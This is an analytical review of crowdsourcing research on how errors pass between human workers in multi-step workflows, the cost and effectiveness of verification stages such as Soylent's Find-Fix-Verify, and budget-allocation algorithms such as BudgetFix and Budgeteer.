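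People made fewer errors when tasks were split into pieces, and the difference across the three kinds of task combined is very unlikely to be due to chance. For receipts, the fitted model estimates that people got the total wrong about 10% of the time with the whole receipt and 5% with the split one, though the receipt data alone are too uncertain to establish that splitting halves the errors. A running total takes about ten additions, and one slip makes it wrong, so by the product rule these rates correspond to slips in about 1% and 0.5% of additions, respectively. Cheng and colleagues suggest that typing each subtotal meant people had less to remember. Splitting made receipts and sorting take longer, but not transcription, perhaps because people with the whole recording were already pausing it as they went.

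Each person in this experiment used their own subtotals a few seconds after typing them, so the results don't show how people treat a stranger's subtotals. Many tasks are also harder to split into self-contained pieces than this one, in which people could add each price without seeing the others.

### Early guesses that mislead later workers

Workers in the blurred-text experiment by Little and colleagues did receive strangers' work. For each of 12 passages, the researchers collected 16 attempts from workers who saw nobody else's guesses and 16 from workers who took turns, each seeing the latest guess for every word. The two arrangements did about equally well on average, but workers taking turns got one passage badly wrong. It began "Please do not touch anything in this house." By the eighth turn, they had arrived at "Please do ask anything you need me," followed by "Everything is going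 fine." This made some sense, and the next eight workers changed almost nothing, finishing with 30% of the words right. Several people who worked alone read nearly all of the same passage, so the blur alone doesn't explain the errors. One worker on a different passage commented that it was hard to see anything but the words already filled in.

Little and colleagues' method of choosing the final text made this worse. For each word, they took the most common guess over all sixteen turns, so a worker who left a guess alone was in effect voting for it. Sixteen such votes may reflect only one or two independent opinions, and a single plausible mistake can become a shared error because the workflow shows it to everyone. Workers who saw earlier guesses also spent less time on the text (130 seconds on average, against 159 for those working alone).

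Little and colleagues also calculated how many words would have been right if a perfect judge had picked the correct guess whenever any worker had made it. The separate attempts would then have been more accurate, with 76% of words right against 71%. With only 12 passages, that gap could easily be due to chance.

Workers also followed each other when inventing company names. For an online chat firm, the first worker to take a turn proposed five names containing "chat", and so did each of the next two. The word appeared three times in the corresponding fifteen names from people working alone. Ratings varied less among names produced in turns, which may be why the best name usually came from someone working alone. About 83% of revisions to photograph descriptions kept some of the existing text, but this did little harm.

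Little and colleagues suggest running several sequences side by side for a few turns and continuing only the best one. They didn't test this, but it would limit the damage from one bad start, as long as someone can tell which sequence is best.

*Understanding Crowdsourcing Workflow* (Goto, Ishida and Lin, 2016) uses a mathematical model to search for the best workflow under various conditions, choosing between taking turns and working in parallel. The more the workers differed in ability, the more parallel work the best workflow contained, presumably because collecting several attempts helps when any one of them may be poor. Taking turns was better when average ability was well above or well below the middle. These conclusions are about modelled workers, and the model accounts for the spread of ability, the difficulty of improving the work and the requester's preferences. The passage about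 the house failed because a wrong reading looked convincing, and a requester using the model would have to judge that risk separately.

### A fictional terrorist plot in five steps

In all of Little and colleagues' experiments, the later worker had the same job as the earlier one and could at least see the photograph or the blurred text. Li, Manns and colleagues studied a chain of different jobs in *Dropping the Baton?* (2019). They hired 325 workers on Mechanical Turk for an exercise adapted from the training of intelligence analysts. The workers had to find where four named terrorists would set off a bomb at 9 am on 30 April 2003. The target was the New York Stock Exchange. The workers were given 15 invented intelligence reports, mostly about 400 words long. Ten contained relevant information and five were deliberately misleading.

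The work went through five steps:

1. Three workers rate how relevant each document is, and the majority decides whether to keep it.
2. One worker extracts the important facts from each remaining document, and another corrects and completes the list.
3. Three workers tag each extract with any possible target it mentions and with the known facts it bears on. Software then gathers the extracts about each location into a profile.
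4. Three workers rate how likely each location is to be the target.
5. One worker explains in a short account why the winning location is the target, and another revises it.

Every step already had some redundancy or verification. In one version of the experiment, workers received whatever the previous workers had produced. In the other, the researchers gave workers the correct input at each step, regardless of what earlier workers had produced. The two versions shared the first step because it always started from the same 15 documents.

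### How the workers lost the answer

The workers in step 1 kept seven of the ten relevant documents and two of the five misleading ones. One of the three relevant documents they rejected was the only one about the Stock Exchange.

Two of the rejected documents referred to terrorists only by aliases, which a different document revealed. The Stock Exchange document was probably one of these, since the terrorist with access to the building worked there under a false name. None of the three workers who read that document alone could have known that it mattered, and a larger panel would probably have rejected it just as firmly. The requester caused this shared error by splitting up the material. The third rejected document named a terrorist, but most of its readers still voted against it. That looks more like carelessness, which extra votes might have corrected.

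In step 2, the workers wrote 16 extracts from the nine remaining documents. They recovered only about half of the 19 facts on the researchers' list and introduced new mistakes. For example, one extract had the owner of a carpet shop announcing that he would pick up a carpet, when it was a customer who would do so. (The "carpet" was in fact the explosives.)

Step 3 produced eight location profiles, three of them from misleading documents. None was for the Stock Exchange, so the workers in step 4 could not choose it. They gave the highest rating to an apartment in Queens where two of the terrorists were registered under their aliases. "USA" was a close second. The false locations also cost money, because step 4 needed 24 workers for eight profiles and would have needed 15 for the five correct ones.

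The final account contained one of the six key facts on the researchers' list. When the workers in step 5 received the correct profile instead, they included all six.

The difference between one fact and six mostly reflects whether the writers had the right profile. In the correct-input version, the researchers put the correct input back before every step, so errors couldn't carry over to the next one. The result therefore doesn't show that a good step 1 alone would have let the crowd solve the mystery. Step 2 would probably still have been a weak point, since workers there missed much of the evidence even when they had all ten relevant documents.

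### Inherited errors, compounding errors and accidental cures

Li and colleagues sort the consequences of an earlier mistake into three kinds. The missing Stock Exchange document is an *inherited error* in every step after the first, and so is the carpet story, which remained in the final account.

Their *compounding errors* are new mistakes that bad input helps to cause, a narrower meaning than error compounding in general. In step 5, for instance, the writers connected the false carpet story with true information about the explosives. Bad input also seemed to make people work worse. In step 3, careless explanations such as "good" became more common when the extracts came from other workers, mostly for extracts about aliases and phone numbers that meant little by themselves. This complicates the simple model with cures, in which workers spoil right answers at a constant rate. If garbled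 input raises that rate, later steps will do worse than measurements on clean input suggest. (The boundary between the categories is not always clear. Li and colleagues count irrelevant extracts from wrongly kept documents as compounding errors, though a worker who accurately copies from the wrong document has arguably just inherited the mistake.)

An *accidental cure* happens when later workers remove an error without being asked to look for one. In step 3, workers discarded three irrelevant extracts because they couldn't connect them to anything in the known facts. In step 4, they rated irrelevant locations as unlikely targets. In step 5, the writers left two irrelevant items out of the profile.

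All of these corrections removed false information. Li and colleagues report that later workers also made up for missing information to some extent, and this is partly true. Some workers in step 4 reasoned that the target must be near the carpet shop in New Jersey where the terrorists kept the explosives, and the apartment they chose is at least in the right city. But nobody restored the missing document, and without it the workers could get closer to the answer by reasoning from the remaining evidence but had no way to reach it.

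### Why workers trusted what they received

Most workers treated their input as correct, even though they had been told in the instructions that it came from previous workers. Li and colleagues compare this with "teammate inaccuracy blindness", a term from research on teams for the habit of assuming a partner's work is sound. Workers also spent about as long on other workers' output as on correct input. None of the differences in time was statistically significant, although the extraction step came fairly close (p = 0.079).

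Gullibility does not explain all of this, because workers in the last three steps received only the previous step's output. Expert analysts who doubt a colleague's conclusion usually return to the raw material, but these workers had none. *CrowdIA* (Li, Luther and North, 2018) reports a preliminary study for an earlier version of the workflow, in which individuals completed all five steps alone and could then revise. Everyone who attempted the difficult mystery needed to go back and change earlier work, which workers in a one-way chain cannot do.

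Some workers in the 2019 experiment recognised that their input was poor, and a few explained what was missing. Li and colleagues therefore propose letting workers report bad input and send it back to the previous step, with a limit on the number of rounds. They didn't test how often workers would do this or how many false alarms they would raise. *CrowdTrace* (Li, Belghith and colleagues, 2020), by some of the same researchers, describes a tool that lets an analyst outside the chain trace a conclusion back through the steps to find and repair the error behind it. The tool worked well in their user study.

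### How much each worker should see

If readers rejected the crucial document because they saw it alone, showing each reader more documents should help. Li and colleagues tried this by running the whole workflow with three items per slice, and again with all the items in one slice. An item is a document, an extract or a profile, depending on the step.

| | One item per slice | Three items | All items |
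|---|---|---|---|
| Workers needed for one run | 137 | 49 | 13 |
| Relevant documents kept in step 1 (of 10) | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Extracts written in step 2 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Relevant documents ignored in step 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Profiles in step 3 (from misleading documents) | 8 (3) | 7 (3) | 4 (2) |
| Location chosen in step 4 | Apartment in Queens | New York State | Springfield, Virginia |
| Key facts in the final account (of 6) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

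With larger slices, the crowd kept the crucial Stock Exchange document in step 1, but nobody extracted the information about the Stock Exchange in step 2. When all items were in one slice, a single extractor received 14 documents, and a single reviewer then checked the work. Together they produced seven extracts and ignored half of the relevant documents.

The success in step 1 is also less impressive for the largest slices than it looks. Three workers each rated all 15 documents, and two of them gave careless explanations for every one. The majority kept 14 of the 15, including four of the five misleading ones. A panel that approves nearly everything will rarely miss the important document. The three-item slices are better evidence that context helps, since those workers kept nine relevant documents while rejecting at least some of the misleading ones. (The paper is inconsistent about how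 many misleading documents they kept. It gives one in the results for step 1 and three in the results for step 2, and the number of workers hired for step 2 fits three.)

Li and colleagues say larger slices helped extractors filter out misleading documents, but the numbers don't really support this. With three-item slices, the extractors ignored one of three misleading documents and three of nine relevant ones, a third of each. With all items together, they ignored two of four misleading documents and five of ten relevant ones, half of each. It seems at least as likely that they were skipping documents regardless of whether they were misleading.

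Workers clearly paid less attention as slices grew. Each version of step 1 asked for 45 explanations in total, and the number of careless ones rose from 1 to 7 to 30. Extra context could still help workers who read it. One extractor with a three-document slice matched phone numbers in one report to their owners' employment details in another, which nobody with a single document could have done.

Large slices worked better in Step 4. Workers who saw several profiles could compare them and eliminate the weak ones, and none of them gave a careless explanation. Li and colleagues judged their reasoning to be better, even though Springfield is much further from the Stock Exchange than Queens is. They recommend choosing the slice size separately for each step, with several documents at a time for selection, small slices for extraction and large ones for comparing candidates. This advice is sensible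 and fits what Cheng and colleagues found, because a small piece helps when it contains everything the worker needs. But nobody tested the recommended combination on this mystery, so we don't know whether it would have led workers to the Stock Exchange.

### What one mystery can establish

Apart from the final step, Li and colleagues ran each version essentially once, on one mystery. One of their results suggests that luck may have played a large part. In step 2, the workers with faulty input extracted more of the listed facts than the workers with correct input, even though they had fewer relevant documents. The instructions and seven of those documents were the same in both versions. The researchers suspected that workers were confused by the task and stopped at the minimum, so they repeated the step with 38 new workers and required at least two extracts per document. Most wrote exactly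 two, and the quality didn't improve. If different people can produce such different results from the same documents, a gap between 16 extracts and 12 is weak evidence about the effect of slice size.

The comparison of slice sizes has two further problems. First, larger slices meant far fewer workers. Step 1 used 45 people in the one-item version but only three in the all-items version, where two careless people could decide the outcome for every document. Second, the versions no longer had the same input after step 1. Extractors started with 9, 12 or 14 documents, so it is hard to separate the effect of slice size from the effect of what earlier workers had kept.

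The evidence for the final step is better because Li and colleagues repeated it four more times for every version. All the new accounts based on the correct profile were complete and coherent. Of the four based on the crowd's profile from one-item slices, three repeated the false carpet story, and the fourth was a single careless line. We can be fairly confident that writers at the end of a chain will pass on a false statement they cannot check. In the repeats, three writers also introduced an error from outside the chain by copying their accounts from news reports of the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, which were recent at the time.

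The researchers also set a low bar for recruitment, accepting workers from any country with more than 90% of their past work approved. The earlier *CrowdIA* experiment hired only workers in the United States and got better results. Five workers solved an easy mystery with three documents, and 76 workers solved a moderate one with nine. In the moderate one, workers let through one useless extract and mistook a witness for a suspect. Later workers left the extract untagged and chose the real murderer over the witness, so neither error reached the final result.

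The difficult mystery in *CrowdIA* was a 13-document version of the terrorist plot, and 135 workers came close to solving it. All ten relevant documents passed step 1, partly because software kept the seven that directly mentioned a known fact about the attack. The workers wrote 18 useful extracts, but none mentioned that one of the terrorists worked at the Stock Exchange. The Stock Exchange still reached the last comparison in step 4, where it lost by one vote to the New Jersey town with the carpet shop. The researchers think it lost because the profile was incomplete.

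This attempt may have got so much further because of better workers, the automatic rule, the two fewer documents or luck. Majority voting also let through at least one odd idea. Two workers independently tagged the extract "I will be in my office on April 30 at 9:00AM" with Tel Aviv, where a real suicide bombing had taken place on that date in 2003. Each extract went to three workers, so two who remembered the same news story were enough to make Tel Aviv a candidate.

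## Built systems: what checking cost and what it caught

Workers in the terrorist-plot experiment passed on many of the mistakes they received, partly because they had no way to send bad input back. Designers of crowd systems for regular use usually pay some workers to check others' work, and a few have published what the checking cost and which errors it caught.

The most detailed accounts are of Soylent, an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent a writer's paragraphs to workers on Mechanical Turk. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes a shortening service, Shortn, and a proofreading service, Crowdproof. The paper's rule of thumb is that about 30% of the raw work on open-ended tasks like these is poor. Some workers did as little as possible. One was given a school essay full of errors, corrected a single misspelled word and stopped. Others did too much. One was asked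 to reword a phrase and put ten synonyms in a row into the sentence. Workers also added errors, such as changing the title *Of Mice and Men* to *Of Mice*.

### Find, Fix, Verify

Bernstein and colleagues' answer was to divide the editing into three stages, each with different jobs.

In Shortn's Find stage, ten workers each mark at least one area of the paragraph that could be shorter. The software keeps every area, or "patch", that at least 20% of them marked. If workers are slow to turn up, the stage can close with only six. At least two people have to agree in either case, since 20% of six is more than one.

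In the Fix stage, five workers see the patch highlighted in its paragraph. They can read the whole paragraph but edit only the text around the patch, which restrains overeager workers. They also vote on whether to cut the patch altogether.

In the Verify stage, five workers see the different rewrites in random order. Each must flag at least one rewrite with bad spelling, grammar or style and at least one that changes the meaning, and software removes any rewrite that a majority flags. Crowdproof's verifiers vote for the best correction instead. Nobody who took part in Fix may verify, so workers can't vote for their own rewrites. Fix and Verify can each go ahead with three workers if necessary.

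Bernstein and colleagues separated finding problems from fixing them, although having one person do both would be cheaper, because lazy workers would always choose the easiest problem and leave the hard ones. With the jobs separated, workers have to deal with the patch they receive. The separation also shows which edits address the same problem, so software can offer them to the writer as alternatives.

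The 20% rule is lenient, as a selection rule should be. Suppose each worker independently has a 30% chance of marking a particular flaw. With ten workers, the flaw reaches the Fix stage 85% of the time, compared with 5% under a majority rule. If the stage closes with six workers, the 85% drops to 58%. Closing early therefore saves waiting time, but more flaws never reach the Fix stage.

### The bill for one paragraph

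Shortening an average paragraph, which had two patches, cost $1.41. The table breaks this cost down by stage and compares it with the cost of using one worker per step and no verification. The number of jobs is calculated from the pay.

| Stage | Pay per job | Jobs per paragraph | Cost | Cost with one worker per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | $0.08 | about 7 | $0.55 | $0.08 |
| Fix | $0.05 | about 10 | $0.48 | $0.10 |
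| Verify | $0.04 | 9 or 10 | $0.38 | none |
| Total | | about 26 | $1.41 | $0.18 |

(The worker counts that Bernstein and colleagues report come to about 52 per paragraph. These don't fit the payments, since 52 people at even 4 cents each would cost more than $2.)

The full workflow cost nearly eight times as much as the bare one. Of the $1.23 difference, only $0.38 went to verification, and the other $0.85 went to extra finders and extra rewrites. Some of this money paid for choice as well as reliability, because Shortn lets the writer pick a length with a slider and needs several acceptable rewrites of each patch to offer many lengths.

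The stages also added delay. The median working time across all three was just under two minutes, but the median wait for workers to accept the jobs was 18.5 minutes. Paragraphs from one highly technical text took between two and eight hours. Bernstein and colleagues calculated that paying 1 cent per job would lower the cost to $0.30 per paragraph. In their experience, lower pay slows the later stages without making the work worse.

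### How much the verifiers removed

Bernstein and colleagues checked the grammar of all 126 rewrites from their trial of Shortn on five texts and found that 37 (29%) were ungrammatical. The verifiers had removed 19 of these, along with 15 of the 89 grammatical ones. Of the 92 rewrites left, 18 were ungrammatical, so verification reduced the error rate only from 29% to 20%.

Counting each judgment separately, the verifiers got 33 of 126 decisions wrong, about 26%. (Bernstein and colleagues give 137 as the denominator, but their result of 26.1% fits 126.) Accepting every rewrite would have produced 37 errors. Five independent voters would do about as well as the verifiers if each flagged a bad rewrite half the time and a good one 30% of the time.

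This is probably too harsh on the verifiers. The researchers counted only grammatical errors, but verifiers also had to reject rewrites that changed the meaning, so some of the 15 "good" rewrites may have deserved rejection. The instructions also required every verifier to flag something, even if all the rewrites were fine.

Word's grammar checker caught 13 of the 37 bad rewrites for free. Together, the checker and the verifiers caught 24, so the verifiers added 11. Verifying all 24 paragraphs at $0.38 each cost about $9, or roughly 83 cents for each of those 11 bad rewrites, compared with 5 cents to write a rewrite.

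More rounds of verification would help, but at a high price. In this trial a bad rewrite survived with probability 18/37 and a good one with probability 74/89, so one round multiplies the odds that a surviving rewrite is bad by

$$\frac{18/37}{74/89} \approx 0.59.$$

If further rounds worked equally well and made independent mistakes, it would take four rounds in total to bring the share of bad rewrites below 5%. The four rounds would cost about $1.52 per paragraph, more than the original workflow, and would throw away about half of the good rewrites.

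Some errors came from dividing the work. In one sentence with two patches, one worker cut the words in brackets and another cut the main phrase they belonged to. Either cut might have been fine alone. When workers voted to remove a patch, nobody was assigned to repair the sentence around the gap, which often left wrong capitals or punctuation. Kittur (2015), in *Corralling Crowd Power*, an introduction to a reprint of the Soylent paper, sees this as an important limitation, because quality can suffer when a change affects a large area or several separate areas that have to fit together.

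### Proofreading, where most losses came early

For Crowdproof, Bernstein and colleagues used five short texts in which they had counted 49 errors. The finders marked patches containing 33 of them, or 67%, and the later stages corrected 29 of those 33, or 88%. From end to end the workflow therefore corrected

$$0.67 \times 0.88 \approx 59\%$$

of the errors. Of the 20 errors that remained, 16 had been outside every patch that the finders passed on. The other four all shared a patch with at least one other error, and the fixers corrected only the most noticeable problem.

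The finders caught all 9 errors in a paragraph about marketing, but only 5 of 12 in one by a student writing in a second language. Workers did not know that "GUI" stands for "graphical user interface", so they couldn't tell that the student meant the plural. More voters with the same background would not have helped much. Word's checker found 15 of the 49 errors, including 7 that the finders had missed, so the two together flagged 40. The five texts cost $17.22, or about 59 cents for each error corrected.

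Verification looks much more effective in Crowdproof than in Shortn. Of the 62 different corrections that workers proposed, 28 (45%) were ungrammatical, yet the verifiers' choices fixed 88% of the errors that the finders had caught. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that workers are much better at verifying than at writing, but Shortn's poor result suggests a narrower explanation, that Crowdproof's verifiers had an easier task. They only had to recognise the best of several candidates, and one good candidate was enough, whereas Shortn's verifiers had to decide which rewrites to keep.

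### When checking means doing the work again

In *Crowdsourcing County-Level Data on Early COVID-19 Policy Interventions in the United States*, Ritchie, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2021) collected the dates when counties closed businesses, schools, colleges and religious services, and when they ordered people to stay at home. They used volunteers first, then workers on Mechanical Turk at $15 an hour. Such dates take more work to check than grammar, because a reader can see bad grammar in the sentence itself. Many answers were wrong. Some people gave the date of a news article instead of the date the order took effect, and others reported a recent measure instead of the first.

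The researchers collected up to eight paid answers per county in three states. With eight answers, the median date was off by about two days on average. A judge who always picked the best of the eight would have been off by about one day. Most of the benefit of extra answers came from the first three.

They also designed two verification jobs. In one, workers checked whether the date appeared in the sources provided, and in the other, they followed a checklist based on common mistakes. The error rates from the two did not differ much. Verification could greatly reduce the errors, but only with five verifiers. Each verifier cost $3.68 per date, or $18.40 per county for all five measures, so five verifiers cost $92 per county. Checking all 3,243 counties in the United States would have cost nearly $300,000. Ritchie and colleagues gave up on paid verification and used the median of three answers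 instead.

At $15 an hour, $3.68 pays for up to 15 minutes of work on a single date. Verifiers had to find the relevant passage, or look for a source themselves if the first person hadn't given one, and then interpret it. For example, if an article says that an order takes effect at close of business on Friday, the verifier needs to know when the article came out. Ritchie and colleagues found that verification often took longer than collecting the data.

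Choosing workers with low past error rates did not solve the problem either. The researchers invited 64 such workers to answer for counties in Massachusetts, and found no significant difference between their error rates and those of ordinary workers from the state. In that round, the earliest answer was on average closer to the truth than the median, although taking the earliest answer had done badly at first. The researchers suspect that more people were reporting recent measures as time passed. If so, the workers shared an error that taking the median does not remove.

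### Sending reviewers to the likeliest errors

A requester who can't afford to check everything can try to predict which work is bad. *Argonaut* (Haas, Ansel and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that did this for price lists such as restaurant menus. Software extracted what it could from a business's website, and a worker then corrected the result or typed out the whole list, which could take hours. Over almost three years, workers spent more than half a million hours on 1.3 million tasks.

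Voting was impractical because two correct versions of a menu can differ in many small ways. Instead, one worker did each task, and more trusted workers reviewed some of the results, some of them twice. The budget allowed an average of 1.56 workers per task, or a little over one review for every two tasks.

A statistical model chose which tasks to review by predicting what share of the lines a reviewer would change. Its inputs included how long the worker had taken, how much of the software's output they had changed and how they had done on past tasks. The system also sent a random sample of tasks to reviewers and trained the model only on that sample, because the tasks picked by the model would have included too many bad ones.

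Haas and colleagues compared this with reviewing tasks at random. A random review of 20% of tasks finds about 20% of what a review of every task would find. With the same budget, the directed system found 118% more, or about 44% of what a full review would find. The table gives the same calculation for each budget they tested, with one review of every task as 100%.

| Reviews per 100 tasks | Errors found at random | Errors found when directed |
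|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 44% |
| 40 | 40% | 61% |
| 60 | 60% | 81% |
| 80 | 80% | 97% |
| 100 | 100% | 116% |

The last figure is above 100% because the best plan was to review some tasks twice and skip others. Choosing which tasks to review helps most when there are few reviews. In 62% of tasks, reviewers changed less than 2.5% of the lines, so reviewing a task picked at random was usually a waste of time.

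These figures count every line that a reviewer changed as an error found, which overstates how many errors review caught. For 71 tasks in which the first review had changed more than 5% of the lines, two of the researchers compared the versions before and after review without knowing which was which. The review had improved 51 tasks, made 7 (about 10%) worse and made no clear difference to 13.

The first and second reviews mostly made their largest changes to different tasks. Among the 39,180 tasks that went through both, about 25% of the most-changed fifth in the first review were also in the most-changed fifth in the second, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Haas and colleagues suggest that second reviewers may be better at spotting difficult errors, or that first reviewers' attention drifts. Some edits may also have been a matter of taste, in which case a third reviewer would have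 found plenty to change.

Information about the task predicted errors better than information about the worker. A co-author's blog post, *Argonaut: Processing Complex Work with the Crowd* (2015), attributes this to long employment. Half of the workers had stayed for more than two and a half years, and by then the difficulty of a task mattered more than who did it. Methods that estimate which workers to trust, like the one by Karger and colleagues, are therefore less useful in a crowd that has already lost its worst members. Such a crowd is expensive to build, though. New workers on Argonaut studied a guide for several days, passed a test and then had every task reviewed for four weeks.

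### Larger jobs and plans made by the crowd

Knowledge Accelerator, a system by Nathan Hahn, Joseph Chang, Ji Eun Kim and Aniket Kittur, had workers gather material from the web and combine it into an article that answered a question, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain. Carnegie Mellon University (2016) put the cost at about $100 per article, and less for a simple list. The researchers tried it on 11 questions. Although each worker saw only part of the article, people rated the finished articles above the top Google results, except when those were travel sites. However, the ratings don't show how many false statements remained in the articles, or how much of the $100 was spent on keeping false statements out.

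The designers of all these systems had planned the stages themselves. Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012), in *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic*, left the planning to the crowd as well. Workers could split a job into smaller jobs, which other workers could do or split again. This was only partly successful without supervision, and the results improved substantially when the requester changed the plan or asked for new solutions. A bad split is a particularly harmful inherited error because it affects everyone who works on the pieces. Someone who checks a single piece may find it good and have no reason to suspect that it answers the wrong question.

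### Is checking easier than producing?

If checking is much easier than producing, a requester can have mediocre workers produce and spend the savings on verification. Crowdproof's results support this, and so do Argonaut's, where reviews usually took less time than the original work, partly because Argonaut promoted fast and accurate workers to reviewer. The county dates are evidence against it.

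Checking seems to be cheap when the output contains nearly everything the checker needs, as with a corrected sentence, but about as expensive as the original work when the checker has to search for the evidence again. Omissions are hard to catch in either case, and most of the errors Crowdproof left uncorrected were ones the finders had missed and nobody looked for again. Ritchie and colleagues suggest asking workers to mark the exact passage that supports each answer. This would make some of the expensive checks cheaper, but they didn't test it, and it wouldn't help with answers based on the wrong document.

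Many tasks also don't need every step to be right. Correcting 59% of a text's errors improves it, even though the result counts as a failure under the product rule. Shortn marks its edits in red and Crowdproof offers a menu of corrections, so the writer does a final, unpaid check. Bernstein and colleagues note that someone in a hurry could skip the Verify stage and accept more errors. Relying on the writer works less well when mistakes are hard to see. When Bernstein and colleagues asked workers to put a passage into the present tense, some changed every verb but one, and a writer who trusted the result might never notice.

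These systems are hard to generalise from because their builders chose the tasks and mostly judged the results themselves. The prices depend on the task, so $1.41 per paragraph and $92 per county are little help in predicting what checking would cost elsewhere. The workflows were also short, so they don't show whether checking at these error rates would keep a fifty-step chain reliable.

The records also contain few fair comparisons. Haas and colleagues compared two ways of spending the same review budget, but nobody ran Soylent with fewer finders and more verifiers, or gave the whole $1.41 to one practised editor. In proofreading, the finders had missed four-fifths of the errors that remained, so moving money from Verify to Find might have corrected more of them. It might also have let more bad corrections through. Only a trial that varied the number of workers at each stage could show which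 effect was larger.

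## Field trials of algorithms that divide a budget among stages

In *BudgetFix*, Tran-Thanh, Huynh and colleagues (2014) came close to running a field trial of this kind. They used an algorithm to set the number of workers at each stage of Soylent's Find-Fix-Verify workflow within a fixed budget, and compared 163 settings of the algorithm with Soylent's own rules.

### How tasks multiply from stage to stage

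Every candidate that one stage passes on creates several tasks at the next. Under Soylent's rules, ten finders reading a sentence can pass on up to five possible mistakes. Each mistake goes to five fixers, so the fixing stage could produce 25 different corrections. If each correction needs five verifiers, the last stage has 125 tasks. Tran-Thanh and colleagues paid 6 cents per finding task, 8 per fixing task and 4 per verifying task, so this sentence would cost $7.60. It would cost $1.20 if the workers all agreed on one mistake and one correction.

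If each candidate needs $r$ tasks and leads to $g$ new candidates on average, a workflow that starts with one candidate needs $r g^{j-1}$ tasks at stage $j$. With $r = 5$ and $g = 2$, the tenth stage has 2,560 tasks, and with $g = 1.2$ it has about 26. A requester can stop the growth by keeping only the leading candidate at each stage, but the workflow fails if the right candidate isn't in the lead when the others are dropped.

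### Dropping weak candidates early

In BudgetFix, the requester sets a budget $B$ for each sentence and a price $c$ for each kind of task. The algorithm chooses the largest number of tasks $N$ for each stage so that

$$N_{\text{find}}c_{\text{find}} + N_{\text{fix}}c_{\text{fix}} + N_{\text{verify}}c_{\text{verify}} \le B.$$

It assumes that each sentence contains exactly one mistake, and it makes three assumptions about workers:

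- Finders mark the true place of the mistake more often than any other single place.
- Fixers who see the true place correct something more than half the time, and fixers who see a wrong place answer "nothing to fix" more than half the time.
- Verifiers approve a right correction more than half the time and a wrong one less than half the time.

These assumptions rule out most shared errors. If most finders mistake a rare but correct word for a misspelling, the first assumption fails and the guarantee below no longer applies.

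After the Find stage, the algorithm passes on every place whose share of the marks is within $\varepsilon$ of the largest share. Suppose five of ten finders mark one word, four mark another and one marks a third. The algorithm passes on the first two words if $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and all three if $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

The algorithm then narrows down the places in elimination rounds. In each round, it assigns the same number of fixers to every remaining place and drops the one that the smallest share of workers treated as a mistake. Finders who marked a place count in its favour. When one place is left, the fixers' corrections for it go through similar rounds, decided by the verifiers' approvals. A weak candidate is therefore dropped after a few tasks, whereas under Soylent's rules it would get the full five. If all the fixers wrote the same correction, the algorithm accepts it and skips the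 Verify stage.

### What the guarantee promises

Tran-Thanh and colleagues proved that, under their first assumption, $N$ finders carry the true place forward with probability at least

$$1 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{2}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, ten finders guarantee only 43%, and guaranteeing 95% takes thirty. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the value they used in their most detailed comparison, the formula gives a negative number for ten finders. Guaranteeing 95% would take 738 finders, costing $44 per sentence.

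The formula is this loose because it comes from a general inequality that holds for any pattern of marks. The actual chances are much better. Even in a bad case, where finders divide almost evenly between the true place and a single wrong one, ten finders carry the true place forward about 95% of the time with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and about 62% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

BudgetFix's stated guarantee is too generous because it doesn't account for the true place being excluded by the cap on how many places the algorithm passes on, which was two to four in the trial. If three places are almost equally popular and the cap is two, the true one is excluded about a third of the time, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

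The Fix and Verify stages have similar bounds. The algorithm divides the budget by choosing the number of tasks for each of the three stages that minimises the sum of the bounds. That sum shrinks exponentially as the budget grows, so the method is sound when the budget is large. At a dollar or two per sentence, the sum can be far above 100%, and the division that minimises it may not be a good one.

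### The saving in the first trial

For the trial, Tran-Thanh and colleagues took sentences from children's stories, computer science textbooks and research articles, and planted one mistake in each. A third of the mistakes were extra letters, a third missing letters and a third grammatical errors. After removing three ambiguous sentences, they had 97. Workers on Mechanical Turk, following Soylent's rules, corrected 86 of them (89%) at an average cost of $1.40.

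BudgetFix was on average 32% cheaper than Soylent across the 124 settings whose accuracy did not differ significantly from Soylent's. Because the trial used only 97 sentences, those settings include some that corrected seven fewer sentences than Soylent. The settings that corrected exactly 86 sentences saved 16% on average, and settings that saved about a third got two or three more sentences wrong.

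Tran-Thanh and colleagues looked more closely at one setting that corrected 86 sentences for $1.08 each, a saving of 23%. The table shows the average number of tasks per sentence.

| | Find | Fix | Verify | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soylent's rules | 10 | 6.1 | 7.6 | $1.40 |
| BudgetFix | 10 | 4.2 | 3.6 | $1.08 |

About half of the 32-cent saving came from the Fix stage and half from the Verify stage. With these settings, BudgetFix uses four fixers when one place in a sentence is sent forward and eight when two are, so an average of 4.2 fixers means only about 4% of sentences had a second place sent forward. Much of the saving at the Verify stage came from skipping verification when the fixers agreed, which a requester could do without the mathematics.

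The other 39 settings were significantly less accurate than Soylent's rules. Tran-Thanh and colleagues attribute this to having only two to four finders or fixers, and recommend at least four of each. Crowdproof's losses also came mostly from the Find stage, so both trials are evidence against cutting spending there.

### More money for harder sentences

BudgetFix gives every sentence the same maximum budget. *Crowdsourcing Complex Workflows under Budget Constraints* (Tran-Thanh, Huynh and colleagues, 2015) introduced Budgeteer, an algorithm that divides one budget among many sentences according to their difficulty.

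Budgeteer first buys three Find answers for every sentence. If all three finders mark the same place, it buys three fixes, and if these also agree, three verifications. A sentence that passes all three stages costs 54 cents and gets no more money. Among the other sentences, Budgeteer gives more money to those for which workers have so far proposed more distinct places and corrections. The part of the budget that depends on the number of places, $k$, grows roughly as $k^2 \ln k$, so it is about three and a half times as large for three places as for two. Within each sentence, Budgeteer then uses elimination rounds, as BudgetFix does.

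The second trial used 100 sentences, some of them from the terms and conditions of shopping websites. To reduce the effect of luck, Tran-Thanh and colleagues collected more answers than any method needed and simulated each method 100 times on random samples of those answers.

| | Cost per sentence | Sentences corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Soylent's rules | $1.38 | 84.4% |
| BudgetFix with its best settings | $0.71 | 85.1% |
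| Budgeteer | $0.75 | 85.3% |

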